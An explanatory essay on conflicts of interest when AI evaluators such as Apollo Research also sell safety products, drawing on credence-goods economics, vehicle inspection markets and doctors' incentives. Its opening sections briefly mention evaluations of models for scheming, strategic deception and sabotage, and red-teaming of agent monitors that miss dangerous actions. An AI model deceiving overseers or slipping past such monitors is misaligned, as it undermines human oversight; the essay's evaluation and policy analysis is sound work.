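# Conflicts of interest when the same party evaluates AI risk and sells the fix

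## What is the conflict, and who in AI both evaluates risk and sells a remedy?

A person or body has a conflict of interest when they gain more from reaching one judgement than another, whether or not the judgement is biased. This has long been a problem in medicine, where the doctor who diagnoses a patient often also earns money from the test, drug or operation that follows. Artificial intelligence now has the same problem. Developers, governments and customers rely on AI evaluators, meaning anyone, inside or outside the developer, who tests an AI system or a developer's practices and reports on their risks. Some of these evaluators also sell mitigations, which are products or services meant to reduce a risk, such as a filter, a monitor, retraining or advice.

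### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, which has offices in London and San Francisco, is a useful first case because it has written openly about its finances, board and conflict-of-interest rules. It started in 2023 and studies what it calls scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. In a typical evaluation, testers give a model a task and a chance to deceive its overseers, then record whether it does. Apollo does this work for AI developers, and its *About* page lists a test of OpenAI's o1 model before its 2024 release and evaluations for "all major labs" in 2025.

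The public mostly sees the results in system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. One entry in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* list concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026. Apollo tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with other recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions.

Until January 2026 Apollo worked under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to a project. It then became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Apollo Research (2026) said it made the change partly because developers wanted more evaluations than a nonprofit could easily supply and because safety research as a whole needed to be much larger. It also expected frontier AI safety to become a large market, and wrote that it meant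 to "build out and shape this market". An organisation can have that aim and believe the danger is real, but the aim gives Apollo a commercial reason to want more spending on remedies for the risks it reports on.

Apollo raised a seed round, led by the investment firm 50Y, to pay for the product work. The new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer, and philanthropy still funds part of its governance work and some of its research. The board had three seats at the time. Apollo reserved the third for a "mission director" and will reserve the sixth if the board grows that far. Mission directors must be independent of the company and its funders, and their mandate lets them put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo. Apollo did not announce a veto for mission directors, and without one, the other two directors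 on a three-seat board can outvote him.

The product is Watcher, a monitor for coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little supervision). According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, it scores each action as it happens and blocks dangerous ones, such as leaking a password or pushing private code to a public site, while letting routine edits through. It also analyses past activity so that a security team can see what its agents have been doing. Apollo's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI* reports that Watcher monitors trillions of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) every month for customers that include multinational enterprises. The same page also presents Apollo's evaluations of frontier models before deployment.

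Apollo's published rules on conflicts of interest are older than all this. They appeared on 26 November 2025, eight weeks before Apollo announced the product arm. In Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the organisation generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. This is close to what auditors know as auditee pays, an arrangement in which the assessed organisation chooses and pays its assessor. Four rules limit what the payment can buy:

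- Apollo accepts no work whose pay depends on the outcome.
- It accepts no miscellaneous grants or investments, outside the evaluation contracts, from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation sits out the evaluation of that organisation.
- Apollo accepts no work that would lead to a misrepresentation of its research.

These rules address the common worry that a client will pay its assessor for a favorable verdict. None of them concerns product sales. Suppose a developer bought Watcher for its own engineers just after Apollo had tested its model. The purchase would be neither a grant nor an investment, and the evaluation fee would not have depended on the result, so the four rules would not restrict the sale. The recusal rule would not apply either, because it covers an employee's stake in the company being tested. The relevant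 stake here is in Apollo, whose value now depends partly on how well Watcher sells. Apollo published only some details of an internal policy, so its staff may well work under stricter rules.

An evaluator could plausibly sell tools to the companies whose models it evaluates. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s product vision* (2026) describes tools for "developers and deployers of AI agents", and those developers include the companies whose models Apollo evaluates.

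The two businesses are closest in monitoring. In 2026 Apollo ran a pilot to red-team Anthropic's auto mode, which means testing it by trying to make it fail or misbehave. Auto mode monitors the coding agent Claude Code and decides whether the agent's next action should go ahead. In September Apollo did the same with OpenAI's equivalent, Codex auto-review, and Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* reports that Apollo is working with OpenAI to fix the weaknesses it found. Watcher does much the same job as these monitors. If Apollo finds that a developer's built-in monitor misses dangerous actions, the finding helps the developer, but it also gives the developer's customers a reason to buy a second monitor from another company.

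Apollo has since said that it will concentrate on embedded evaluations, in which outside staff work inside the developer with access to internal material. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI. This work, too, is partly an assessment of monitoring, since one question is whether anyone would detect a model's reasoning about subverting its overseers.

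The arrangement shows what Apollo could gain from different findings. Nothing here is evidence that Apollo has skewed a finding, since an honest evaluator could have the same arrangement.

### The vocabulary

Economists call a service a credence good when the buyer cannot judge, even afterwards, whether it was needed. Surgery is the usual example, since a patient who feels well after an operation does not know whether they would have felt just as well without it. Much of AI safety is like this. A company that installs a monitor and then has a year without incidents cannot easily tell whether the monitor prevented a disaster or none would have happened anyway. Even with a log of blocked actions, somebody still has to judge what each action would have led to.

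Some findings are easier to check. If a red-teamer hands over a prompt that gets past a filter, the buyer can type it in and see. But the buyer cannot rerun the evaluator's judgement of how likely a real attacker is to find the same prompt, how bad the result would be, and whether the fix is worth its price. That judgement leaves room for inflation, which is reporting a risk as greater than the evidence supports, and for leniency, which is reporting it as smaller. A safety vendor, meaning a company that sells mitigations for AI risks, has reason to inflate, but it can also have reason to be lenient if it evaluates a developer's system and wants that developer's next contract.

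Two more terms come from health care. Supplier-induced demand is the extra demand created when a seller who also advises the buyer recommends more than an informed buyer would choose. It differs from ordinary salesmanship because the buyer came for advice and takes the recommendation as such. Self-referral is a doctor sending a patient to a service in which the doctor has a financial interest, such as a scanner the doctor partly owns. The closest equivalent in AI would be an evaluator that recommends monitoring in its report and then offers to sell the monitor.

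There are two broad ways to keep the roles apart. Structural separation requires different, financially unconnected parties to make the assessment and sell the remedy. A firewall, which is weaker, keeps staff and information apart inside one organisation that does both. Apollo has a separate product arm, but this is not a full firewall because, in monitoring at least, information is meant to pass between research and product staff. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes a monitoring team with a research half and a product half that "feed into each other". The researchers build monitors, the product staff deploy them with customers, and what they learn from customers goes back into the research.

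There is a decent argument for letting the same party evaluate AI risk and sell the remedy. A company that monitors AI agents used by thousands of workers sees failures that no laboratory test would have produced, and strictly separating evaluation from sales would lose that knowledge. Doctors who own their equipment have long made a similar argument, that having it on site improves care. Whether the benefit outweighs the bias is an empirical question, and medicine has far more data on it than AI does.

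### Six arrangements

Apollo's arrangement is only one way to combine the two roles. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED), notes that evaluators have different positions and interests, and that their disclosure practices vary as a result. The details that matter most for a conflict of interest are who pays the evaluator, what else it sells, and who can read its findings.

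The most familiar arrangement is a developer testing its own model. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, describes a process in which internal teams first assess what dangerous things a model can do, then whether the mitigations work. The same company thus assesses the risk, supplies the remedy and judges whether it worked. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this conflict of interest among the main difficulties in deciding who should build evaluations.

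Anthropic, for example, pays for its own testing, writes its own Risk Reports, and sells the safeguarded model, along with Claude Code and its auto mode. Its managers see everything, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot publish all the relevant information for outsiders, because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. In response, Anthropic has let in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR has reviewed several of the Risk Reports, and since October 2026 Anthropic has been giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

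Outside checks still involve the developer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm, or add evidence to, claims about critical safety capabilities and mitigations. Under that definition, an assessment starts from a claim, and the developer makes most of the claims.

The clearest commercial example of the conflict is a red-teaming firm that also sells filters. By 2025, Gray Swan AI, founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, was selling both Shade, which automatically attacks a client's AI system, and Cygnal, which filters out such attacks. The client pays for both and sees the results first. Developers publish some of these results, as Anthropic did when it reported tests with Shade in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5. A client can check whether an attack from Shade works, but it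 is much harder to judge whether Cygnal is the right response or whether a cheaper change to the system would have been enough.

Large security companies have also combined testing with selling protection by acquiring other firms. Cisco, which makes network equipment, bought the AI testing firm Robust Intelligence in 2024. In January 2025 it announced AI Defense, a product that searches a customer's models for weaknesses and blocks attacks on them while they run. Usually only the customer's security team, which pays for the product, reads the findings. The test is part of the sale of the protection, as an optician's eye test is part of the sale of glasses, and buyers probably understand this. The conflict is more serious when readers mistake the test for an independent opinion, and a company that has "validated" its model with such a tool may well present the result to its own customers as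 independent.

Few evaluators also sell products, but those that do are influential because developers and governments read their reports. Apollo is one of them. So, in a different way, is Goodfire, which works on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model from its internal activity). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, names Goodfire as one of four outside assessors, alongside Apollo and two nonprofits, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, under which Goodfire will use its own commercial platform to analyse OpenAI's models. The findings will mainly go to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If the assessment goes well, it will also show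 a very large potential customer what the platform can do.

Goodfire also has a tie unrelated to selling a remedy. Bak-Coleman (2026) notes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over the company. If Anthropic still holds the stake, a competitor of OpenAI partly owns a company that assesses OpenAI.

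A fifth arrangement involves insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in 2025, wrote a safety standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, and it offers certification against the standard and insurance for agents that meet it. The agent's developer pays, and the certificate is meant for the developer's customers. The remedy sold is cover against loss, which doesn't change the agent itself. A certifier that earns only fees gains by passing more applicants, but an insurer that has to pay claims loses money if it passes bad ones, so the company's incentives depend heavily on who bears the losses.

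The last group is professional services firms, which sell both assurance (a formal opinion that something meets a standard) and advice on how to meet the standard. PwC's British firm launched a service called Assurance for AI in June 2025. PwC also advises companies on adopting AI, and in 2024 it became the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses. The client pays for the opinion, which its board and sometimes its own customers read. A similar overlap now exists in the evaluation of frontier models. Anthropic lists Accenture, a consultancy, among its outside evaluators, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but a consultancy can meet that condition and still earn a great deal from the product's success.

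### Evaluators that sell no mitigation

Some evaluators, such as the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, have nothing to sell to the people who read their reports. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that evaluations by governments or other third parties will often have legitimacy because the evaluators are independent and free of conflicts of interest, including in choosing which risks to test for. That choice matters because an evaluator that sells monitors can report every result accurately and still spend most of its time on the risks that monitors address.

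Transluce has gone further than most in cutting the financial link. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for the six-week pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and desks. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the full findings. The public version cannot include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed from it. OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on their requests for more access.

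Even Transluce is not a perfect contrast, because its website lists Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, under "Products". Docent helps people understand what an agent did, so it is closer to a measurement tool than to a remedy. But the distinction is slight, because part of Watcher also does little except analyse what agents have done.

An evaluator that sells no remedy avoids one conflict of interest but can still have others. Bak-Coleman, citing METR's own disclosures, notes that one evaluator on METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Embedding auditors in a company also creates social ties. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that seating auditors among a developer's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural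 capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, said that auditors get a badge and a desk, go to the Friday drinks, and before long are almost friends with the people they are supposed to criticise.

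## When does a seller of both diagnosis and treatment gain by misreporting?

An evaluator that also sells remedies gains from misreporting only under certain conditions. Economists have studied these conditions since 1973, when Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the idea of a credence good, with repair services as their typical example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) reviews the work that followed. In Darby and Karni's account, a repair firm that prescribes unneeded work earns more if the customer agrees, but the customer also becomes more likely to go elsewhere. The firm therefore adds unneeded work until a little more would bring in no extra expected profit. The risk of losing customers limits the unneeded work even when nobody enforces a rule, and the limit depends on how easily customers can leave.

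### Three ways to cheat a buyer

Dulleck and Kerschbamer model a buyer who has either a minor or a major problem and knows only the odds of each. A cheap treatment cures the minor problem, and an expensive one cures both. The seller can tell which problem the buyer has and can cheat in three ways. Overtreatment means selling the expensive treatment to a buyer who needed only the cheap one. Undertreatment means supplying the cheap treatment to a buyer who needed the expensive one. Overcharging means supplying the cheap treatment and billing for the expensive one.

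Suppose a firm tests a company's customer-service agent and finds that changing one permission setting would fix the problem. Selling the company a year of monitoring instead would be overtreatment. If the agent needed retraining, changing only the setting would be undertreatment. Billing for a week of expert red-teaming after running an automated scan overnight would be overcharging. An inflated diagnosis helps a seller overtreat or overcharge because the seller has to justify the higher price, while a lenient diagnosis leads to undertreatment.

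Buyers are much more likely to notice undertreatment than overtreatment. A car that needed a new engine still won't run after an oil change, but an owner who needed only an oil change and was sold a new engine has a car that runs well and no reason to complain. In AI, even undertreatment can stay hidden for a long time, because a poorly protected system may work normally until someone attacks it.

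### When honest advice pays

The theory relies mainly on two rules, liability and verifiability. Under liability, a seller must supply a treatment good enough to solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. Under verifiability, the buyer can confirm which treatment the seller supplied, which rules out overcharging. The buyer can confirm this without knowing whether the treatment was necessary.

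A simple example shows how each rule can make honest reporting profitable. Suppose the cheap treatment costs the seller 2 and the expensive one 6, a cure is worth 10 to the buyer, and half of all buyers have a major problem.

With verifiability alone, the seller's incentive to misreport depends on the profit from each treatment. At prices of 6 and 10, the seller earns 4 either way and gains nothing from a false diagnosis. At 4 and 10, the expensive treatment earns 4 and the cheap one only 2, so the seller recommends the expensive one to everybody. At 6 and 8, the cheap treatment earns more, so the seller recommends that one to everybody. Buyers who know the seller's costs can work out these incentives from the prices and will pay more for advice they can trust, so sellers do best by setting prices that make both treatments equally profitable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede that assuming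 buyers know these costs is very strong.

With liability alone, the buyer cannot see what the seller did, so the seller would always bill for the more expensive treatment. Buyers expect this and look only at the higher price, which acts as a flat fee. At a fee of 8, the seller earns most by supplying the cheapest treatment that works, which is also the efficient choice. When both rules apply, only overtreatment remains possible, and the seller has no reason to overtreat as long as the expensive treatment is no more profitable than the cheap one. When neither applies, the seller supplies the cheap treatment and bills for the expensive one. Buyers expect this too, and the market collapses if a cure is not worth enough to them to risk paying for a treatment that may not work.

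An evaluator that sells a mitigation at a profit almost always fails the equal-profit condition. It earns only its testing fee if it finds that a client needs nothing more, but if it finds that the client needs a monitor, it also earns the margin on the monitor for as long as the subscription lasts.

Theory gives only qualified support for letting buyers leave after a diagnosis. Dulleck and Kerschbamer get their main result, honest advice at no extra cost, by assuming that the buyer must take the treatment from whoever made the diagnosis. Under a flat fee, buyers with minor problems subsidise buyers with major ones. If buyers can leave and a second diagnosis is cheap, a rival can attract those with minor problems by offering only the minor repair at a lower price.

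Asher Wolinsky described the resulting market in 1993. Some sellers do only minor repairs, and buyers try them first, as when car owners try a backyard garage before going to a certified dealer. These sellers have no reason to exaggerate, because a buyer who hears that the trouble is major will go elsewhere. The advice is honest, but everyone with major trouble pays for two diagnoses. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version, this arrangement lasts only if a diagnosis costs less than the difference in cost between the two treatments multiplied by the chance that the cheap one is enough. With the figures above, that limit is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If buyers can verify the treatment, they can be free to leave without this duplication, because competition pushes both prices down towards cost and nobody gains from a second opinion.

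The result also assumes that all buyers are alike. When buyers differ, a seller with no competitors may earn more by giving honest advice only to those who probably have minor problems and selling everyone else the expensive treatment without a proper diagnosis.

### A laboratory test

*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) tested the theory on 936 students who played for real money. They played 16 rounds in groups of four buyers and four sellers, with the same costs and values as in the figures above. In each round, sellers posted two prices and buyers decided whether to trade. A seller who got a customer then learned what the customer needed and chose which treatment to provide and which price to charge. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

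The experimenters tested 16 versions of the market by switching four features on and off: liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. Reputation let buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition let them choose among the four sellers. The theory implied that either liability or verifiability alone would be enough for full efficiency. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved. The table gives the results without reputation or competition.

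| Rule in force | Possible trades that took place | Efficiency | Undertreatment among buyers with major trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible |

Liability worked about as well as the theory implied, but verifiability did not help. One reason verifiability failed is that sellers set prices that made both treatments equally profitable only about 4% of the time. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which would have split the gains evenly between buyer and seller if sellers had been honest, but which made the cheap treatment more profitable.

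Equal profits did not make sellers honest either. They remove the reward for lying but give sellers no positive reason to tell the truth. When sellers did post equal-profit prices under verifiability, they overtreated 40% of the buyers who needed only the cheap treatment. Dulleck and colleagues think some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, a seller who honestly treats a minor problem earns 2 while the buyer gains 6. If the seller provides the expensive treatment instead, the seller still earns 2 but the buyer's gain drops to 2.

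Reputation and competition were poor substitutes for liability. When sellers weren't liable and buyers couldn't verify the treatment, reputation raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%, but sellers still undertreated 56% of the buyers with major trouble. Competition lowered prices and raised trade to 73%, but efficiency was only 13%, and 14% when reputation was added. Buyers traded more without getting better treatment. Reputation and competition helped more when buyers could verify the treatment. Efficiency then reached 46%, still far below what liability achieved alone.

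Even with no rule to stop them cheating and no reputation to protect, 27% of sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds. An incentive to misreport is therefore a weak predictor of what any particular seller will do.

The experiment probably overstates how well liability works, because the software did not let a liable seller undertreat. Real liability depends on courts, which often cannot tell whether a treatment worked or whether the customer's own behaviour spoiled it. The experiment also understates the danger of overtreatment, which affected only 2% to 6% of the buyers who needed the cheap treatment in the four markets in the table. Sellers set their own prices and rarely made the expensive treatment more profitable, whereas a doctor may face a fee schedule that does. Diagnosis was also free and always correct. Dulleck and colleagues note that a liable seller who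 is unsure of the diagnosis has a reason to overtreat. A safety vendor that had to pay for every danger it missed would probably recommend many mitigations.

### When the client wants good news

The sellers in the laboratory cheated their own customers, but a seller can also please the customer at somebody else's expense, as Californian garages did in the early 1990s. Most drivers there needed an emissions certificate every two years, and private garages both inspected the cars and sold repairs for those that failed. Over 90% of failed cars had their reinspection at the same garage, usually on the same day, so a garage that wanted repair work had good reason to fail cars. Inspectors could influence the result by warming up a car before measuring its exhaust, or by being lenient when they checked the equipment under the hood.

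*An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) found that drivers could generally give inspectors a reason to help them pass. The benchmark was roadside inspections that state officials made on randomly chosen cars, with no penalty for failing. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2001) estimates that, for comparable cars, inspectors at private garages cut the share that failed from about 40% to about 20%. New-car dealers were not lenient with newer cars, which had warranties covering emissions repairs, presumably because the dealers could do the repair without billing the driver.

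The later study shows why garages were lenient. Hubbard examined 7,519 cars inspected at 29 firms in Fresno in 1992 and traced about a third of them to an inspection in 1990. Among drivers who used one of these firms both times, the estimated chance of returning to the same one was 70% after a pass and 54% after a failure. Firms that failed many cars also attracted fewer customers overall. By Hubbard's estimate, failing one more car a month would eventually cost a firm $46.71 a month in inspection profits, roughly what it might earn from repairing one more car. The figure depends on an assumption about how firms set prices, but it suggests that the incentive to fail cars for repair work was about as strong as the incentive to pass them for repeat business.

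Drivers wanted a pass because a failure cost them money and the pollution mostly harmed other people. An AI developer that hires an evaluator just before a launch may be in a similar position, since much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. Hubbard also thinks the pressure on garages was strong because drivers distrusted them and could easily switch. Customers who can easily leave discourage sellers from recommending unneeded repairs, but they make leniency worse if they want a pass.

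### A worked example

In this invented example, an evaluator tests a developer's model and must call the risk mild or severe, and it also sells a fix.

- A "severe" finding raises the chance of selling the fix from 0.1 to 0.5. The profit on the fix is $400,000, so the finding is worth 0.4 × $400,000 = $160,000 in expected sales.
- The same finding annoys the developer and cuts the chance that it renews the evaluation contract from 0.8 to 0.6. Renewal is worth $300,000, so the expected loss is 0.2 × $300,000 = $60,000.
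- Somebody catches a false report with probability 0.1, which costs the evaluator $500,000. The expected cost of lying is $50,000.

The table compares each kind of false report with an honest one.

| False report | Evaluator may sell the fix | Evaluator may not sell the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Calls a mild risk severe | 160,000 − 60,000 − 50,000 = **+50,000** | −60,000 − 50,000 = **−110,000** |
| Calls a severe risk mild | −160,000 + 60,000 − 50,000 = **−150,000** | 60,000 − 50,000 = **+10,000** |

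An evaluator that may sell the fix gains by overstating risks, not by understating them. A ban on sales makes overstating risks unprofitable, but it also removes the $160,000 from sales that had deterred the evaluator from understating them. The developer still chooses its evaluator, so the evaluator now gains by calling severe risks mild.

The ban makes honesty easier to enforce. Without it, the chance of catching a false report would have to double from 0.1 to 0.2 before inflation became unprofitable. The ban lowers the required chance to just above 0.12, which is enough to make both kinds of lie unprofitable. If the developer also lost the power to renew the contract, the evaluator would have neither a sale nor a renewal at stake and would lose $50,000 by lying in either direction.

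A small stake in the fix would keep this evaluator honest. If the profit on the fix were between $25,000 and $275,000, neither kind of misreporting would be profitable, because the hope of a sale would roughly offset the hope of renewal. Californian garages may have been near such a balance, but they still passed many cars that polluted too much. Regulators could not rely on this balance, because it would shift whenever the price of the fix or the value of the contract changed.

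Two of the example's assumptions can understate the incentive to inflate findings. The example gives leniency and inflation the same chance of being caught, but an incident can expose leniency, whereas few clients find out that a fix was needless. If the chance of catching inflation were only 0.02, inflation would gain $90,000 instead of $50,000. The example also assumes that clients dislike bad news. A security team that needs a reason for a bigger budget may prefer an evaluator that finds severe problems, in which case the hope of renewal also encourages inflation.

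### Leniency under a sales ban

Chile's vehicle inspections resemble the case in the right-hand column of the table. Inspection stations there may not repair cars, sell parts or advertise, but drivers choose which station to use. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied 13 local markets where the government let in additional competitors between 2015 and 2024. Using data on more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old, they compared the same cars and stations before and after a competitor arrived.

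Cars at the existing stations became nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass. The pass rate on the emissions test alone rose from 90% to about 95%, so stations failed about half as many cars for emissions as before. Measured air pollution in these markets rose by about 20%, which makes it unlikely that the cars had simply become cleaner. The estimates are smaller and noisier when Barahona and colleagues don't adjust for each station's long-run trend, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

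Government agents visited the stations about once a week without warning, and the ministry could revoke a station's concession, but neither was enough to prevent the leniency. Leniency increased most when a station that had been alone in its market got its first competitor, because drivers who wanted an easier test could then go elsewhere. Barahona and colleagues therefore propose giving each market to a single operator or assigning drivers to stations. Because all the stations were under the same ban, the study cannot show whether the ban made them more lenient. It shows that inspectors with nothing else to sell can still be lenient when they compete for clients.

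### The case for letting one party do both

Separating diagnosis from treatment also has drawbacks. Afendulis and Kessler (2006), in *Tradeoffs from Integrating Diagnosis and Treatment in Markets for Health Care*, give two reasons to let one expert do both. The expert who made the diagnosis may know things about the problem that are hard to pass on, or may have no reason to pass them on. That expert may also do the repair more cheaply or better, because "half the cost is opening the engine block". In their data on heart patients, they find both gains and losses from combining the roles.

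How much efficiency is lost by separating diagnosis from treatment depends on the service. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that it makes sense for a surgeon who has already opened a patient up to treat the problem as well, while a doctor who has written a prescription saves almost nothing by also preparing the drug.

A red-teamer who has spent weeks getting past a monitor knows which attacks nearly worked and why, and much of that is left out of the written report. This is a good reason for arrangements like Apollo's, in which the people who found weaknesses in OpenAI's Codex auto-review are helping to fix them. It is a weaker reason to let an evaluator sell a standard monitor, since another vendor could read the findings and supply its own.

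An evaluator can also help with repairs without earning more from a worse finding if it agrees, before the test, to a single fee for finding and fixing the weaknesses. That would remove the reason to overstate the weaknesses, but as with any flat fee, the evaluator would save work by finding less to fix, so somebody else would have to test the system again afterwards.

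## Do doctors recommend more of what they sell?

Most of the field evidence on experts who both diagnose a problem and sell the treatment comes from medicine. Doctors seem to recommend more of the care that earns them money, but most of the measured effects are modest. Economists argued for decades about whether there was any effect.

The idea began around 1960, when Milton Roemer, an American public health researcher, observed that places with more hospital beds used more hospital care. He argued that hospitals tend to fill whatever beds they have. In 1974 the Canadian economist Robert Evans similarly argued that doctors with too few patients can make up the lost income by recommending more to each one, which is called supplier-induced demand.

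If Evans was right, training more doctors could raise health spending. Wilensky and Rossiter pointed out in *The Relative Importance of Physician-induced Demand in the Demand for Medical Care* that this would be unusual. In most labour markets, people expect a large increase in the number of workers to lower earnings and prices.

The American economist Victor Fuchs estimated in 1978 that 10% more surgeons per head led to about 3% more operations. Cromwell and Mitchell later found an effect about a third as large, as Gruber and Owings (1994) note in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*.

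### Why counting doctors proves little

A correlation between the number of surgeons in an area and the number of operations there has several possible explanations. Surgeons may create demand, but they may also settle where demand is already high. Generous insurance could both attract surgeons and encourage patients to have surgery. Where surgeons are plentiful, patients also wait and travel less, so even a perfectly informed patient might choose more care.

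Fuchs tried to avoid this problem using two-stage least squares. The first stage predicts how many surgeons an area has from features such as local wages and how urban it is. The second stage tests whether areas with a higher predicted number have more operations. This works only if those features affect operations solely by attracting surgeons. If urban areas also have better insurance, the predicted number is as misleading as the actual one.

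*Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* (Dranove and Wehner, 1994) tested the two-stage method of measuring how much demand doctors create by applying it to births. Obstetricians can hardly persuade women to have babies, so a sound method should have found almost no effect. Instead, the results implied that more obstetricians cause more births. Dranove and Wehner attributed this to at least two faults. The first stage could not isolate the effect of supply, and the second did not properly account for patients who travel to another area for care. If women travel to areas with more obstetricians to give birth, those areas will have more births even if no doctor persuaded anyone to have a baby.

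Much of the early evidence on whether doctors induce demand for surgery relied on a method that finds inducement even where there is practically none. That method can't settle the question, and the test that revealed the flaw doesn't settle it either.

Thomas Rice found in 1984 that in Colorado, a 10% cut in payments to doctors from Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, was associated with a 6.1% rise in the intensity of medical services and a 2.7% rise for surgery. Gruber and Owings consider this the strongest evidence of its kind, but it is still ambiguous. Lower prices may lead patients to ask for more care. A fee cut also gives doctors less reason to sell each service but more lost income to recover. If these two effects cancel out, doctors may be inducing demand even though the amount of care does not change.

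Childbirth allows a better test because it meets two requirements that Ma, Norton and Lee set out in *Mind the information gap*. An outside event must sharply change doctors' income, and there must be two treatments that can replace each other but pay differently.

### Falling births and more caesareans

Births per head in the United States fell by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982. Obstetricians earned about half their income from pregnancy and childbirth. A caesarean paid roughly 40% more than a vaginal birth and often took less time. Over the same period, the caesarean rate more than tripled from 5.5%.

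Gruber and Owings used hospital records of more than 250,000 births to test whether caesareans rose most in the states where births fell most. They compared each state with itself over time, which removes lasting differences between states, and adjusted for the national trend. A 10% fall in births was associated with a 0.97 percentage point rise in the caesarean rate, which averaged 11.9% at the time.

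One objection is that as births fell, the women who still had babies may have been at higher risk. But the estimate barely changed when Gruber and Owings adjusted for birth weight, newborn deaths and the share of first births. The response was larger among privately insured women (1.15 points) than among uninsured women (0.65 points). Financial incentives would explain this, since an obstetrician may never collect the extra fee from an uninsured patient, but the difference was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

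The effect explains little of the rise in caesareans. Falling births account for about 16% of the rise in first-time caesareans, or 32% if the growing number of obstetricians per birth also counts as financial pressure. Obstetricians also recovered little of their lost income this way. A 10% fall in births would have cost them about 5% of their income, and the extra caesareans brought back about 0.5%. They may have made up more of the loss in gynaecology, which the study did not cover, or been reluctant to operate without good reason.

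The estimated effect of doctors' fees on caesarean rates has shrunk. Gruber, Kim and Mayzlin (1999), in *Physician Fees and Procedure Intensity*, found that each extra $100 in fees raised the caesarean rate by 3.9%, or about 0.7 percentage points. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery* repeats the analysis with the same data, restores some births mistakenly left out of the original sample, and attributes much of the original result to coincidental trends. Its estimate is about one percentage point for an extra $1,000, or 0.1 points per $100.

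### When the patient is a doctor

A doctor can induce demand only if the patient knows less than the doctor does. Patients who are themselves doctors should therefore be harder to oversell. Johnson and Rehavi (2015), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, express this in a simple model. An obstetrician does not know whether a particular patient is well informed, but expects that she is with probability *p*. An uninformed patient accepts any recommendation, while an informed one refuses bad advice and resents it. If a caesarean earns an extra profit of π, the obstetrician recommends one whenever the patient's need exceeds

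*best medical threshold* − (1 − *p*)π / 2*p*

with need measured in the same units as profit. If one patient in ten is informed, the obstetrician lowers the threshold by 4.5π. If half are informed, the reduction is 0.5π, and at nine in ten it is only about 0.06π. Even a moderate chance of meeting an informed patient therefore removes most of the bias. If caesareans lose money, π is negative and the obstetrician recommends too few.

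To test the model, Johnson and Rehavi compared 3,286 mothers who were doctors with other mothers from college-educated families, using first births in California from 1996 to 2005. The doctors' caesarean rate was 2.1 percentage points (about 7%) lower after adjustment for age, health and other characteristics. The whole gap came from caesareans that obstetricians decided on after labour had begun, when guidelines are vaguer and there is no time for a second opinion. Choice of hospital explained only about a fifth of the gap.

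In Texas, where the records named the attending obstetrician, mothers who were doctors still had 6.5% fewer caesareans than other mothers with the same obstetrician. The gap was largest for doctors in specialties relevant to childbirth or surgery. Those in other specialties had rates only slightly below average, which suggests that medical knowledge mattered more than income or status.

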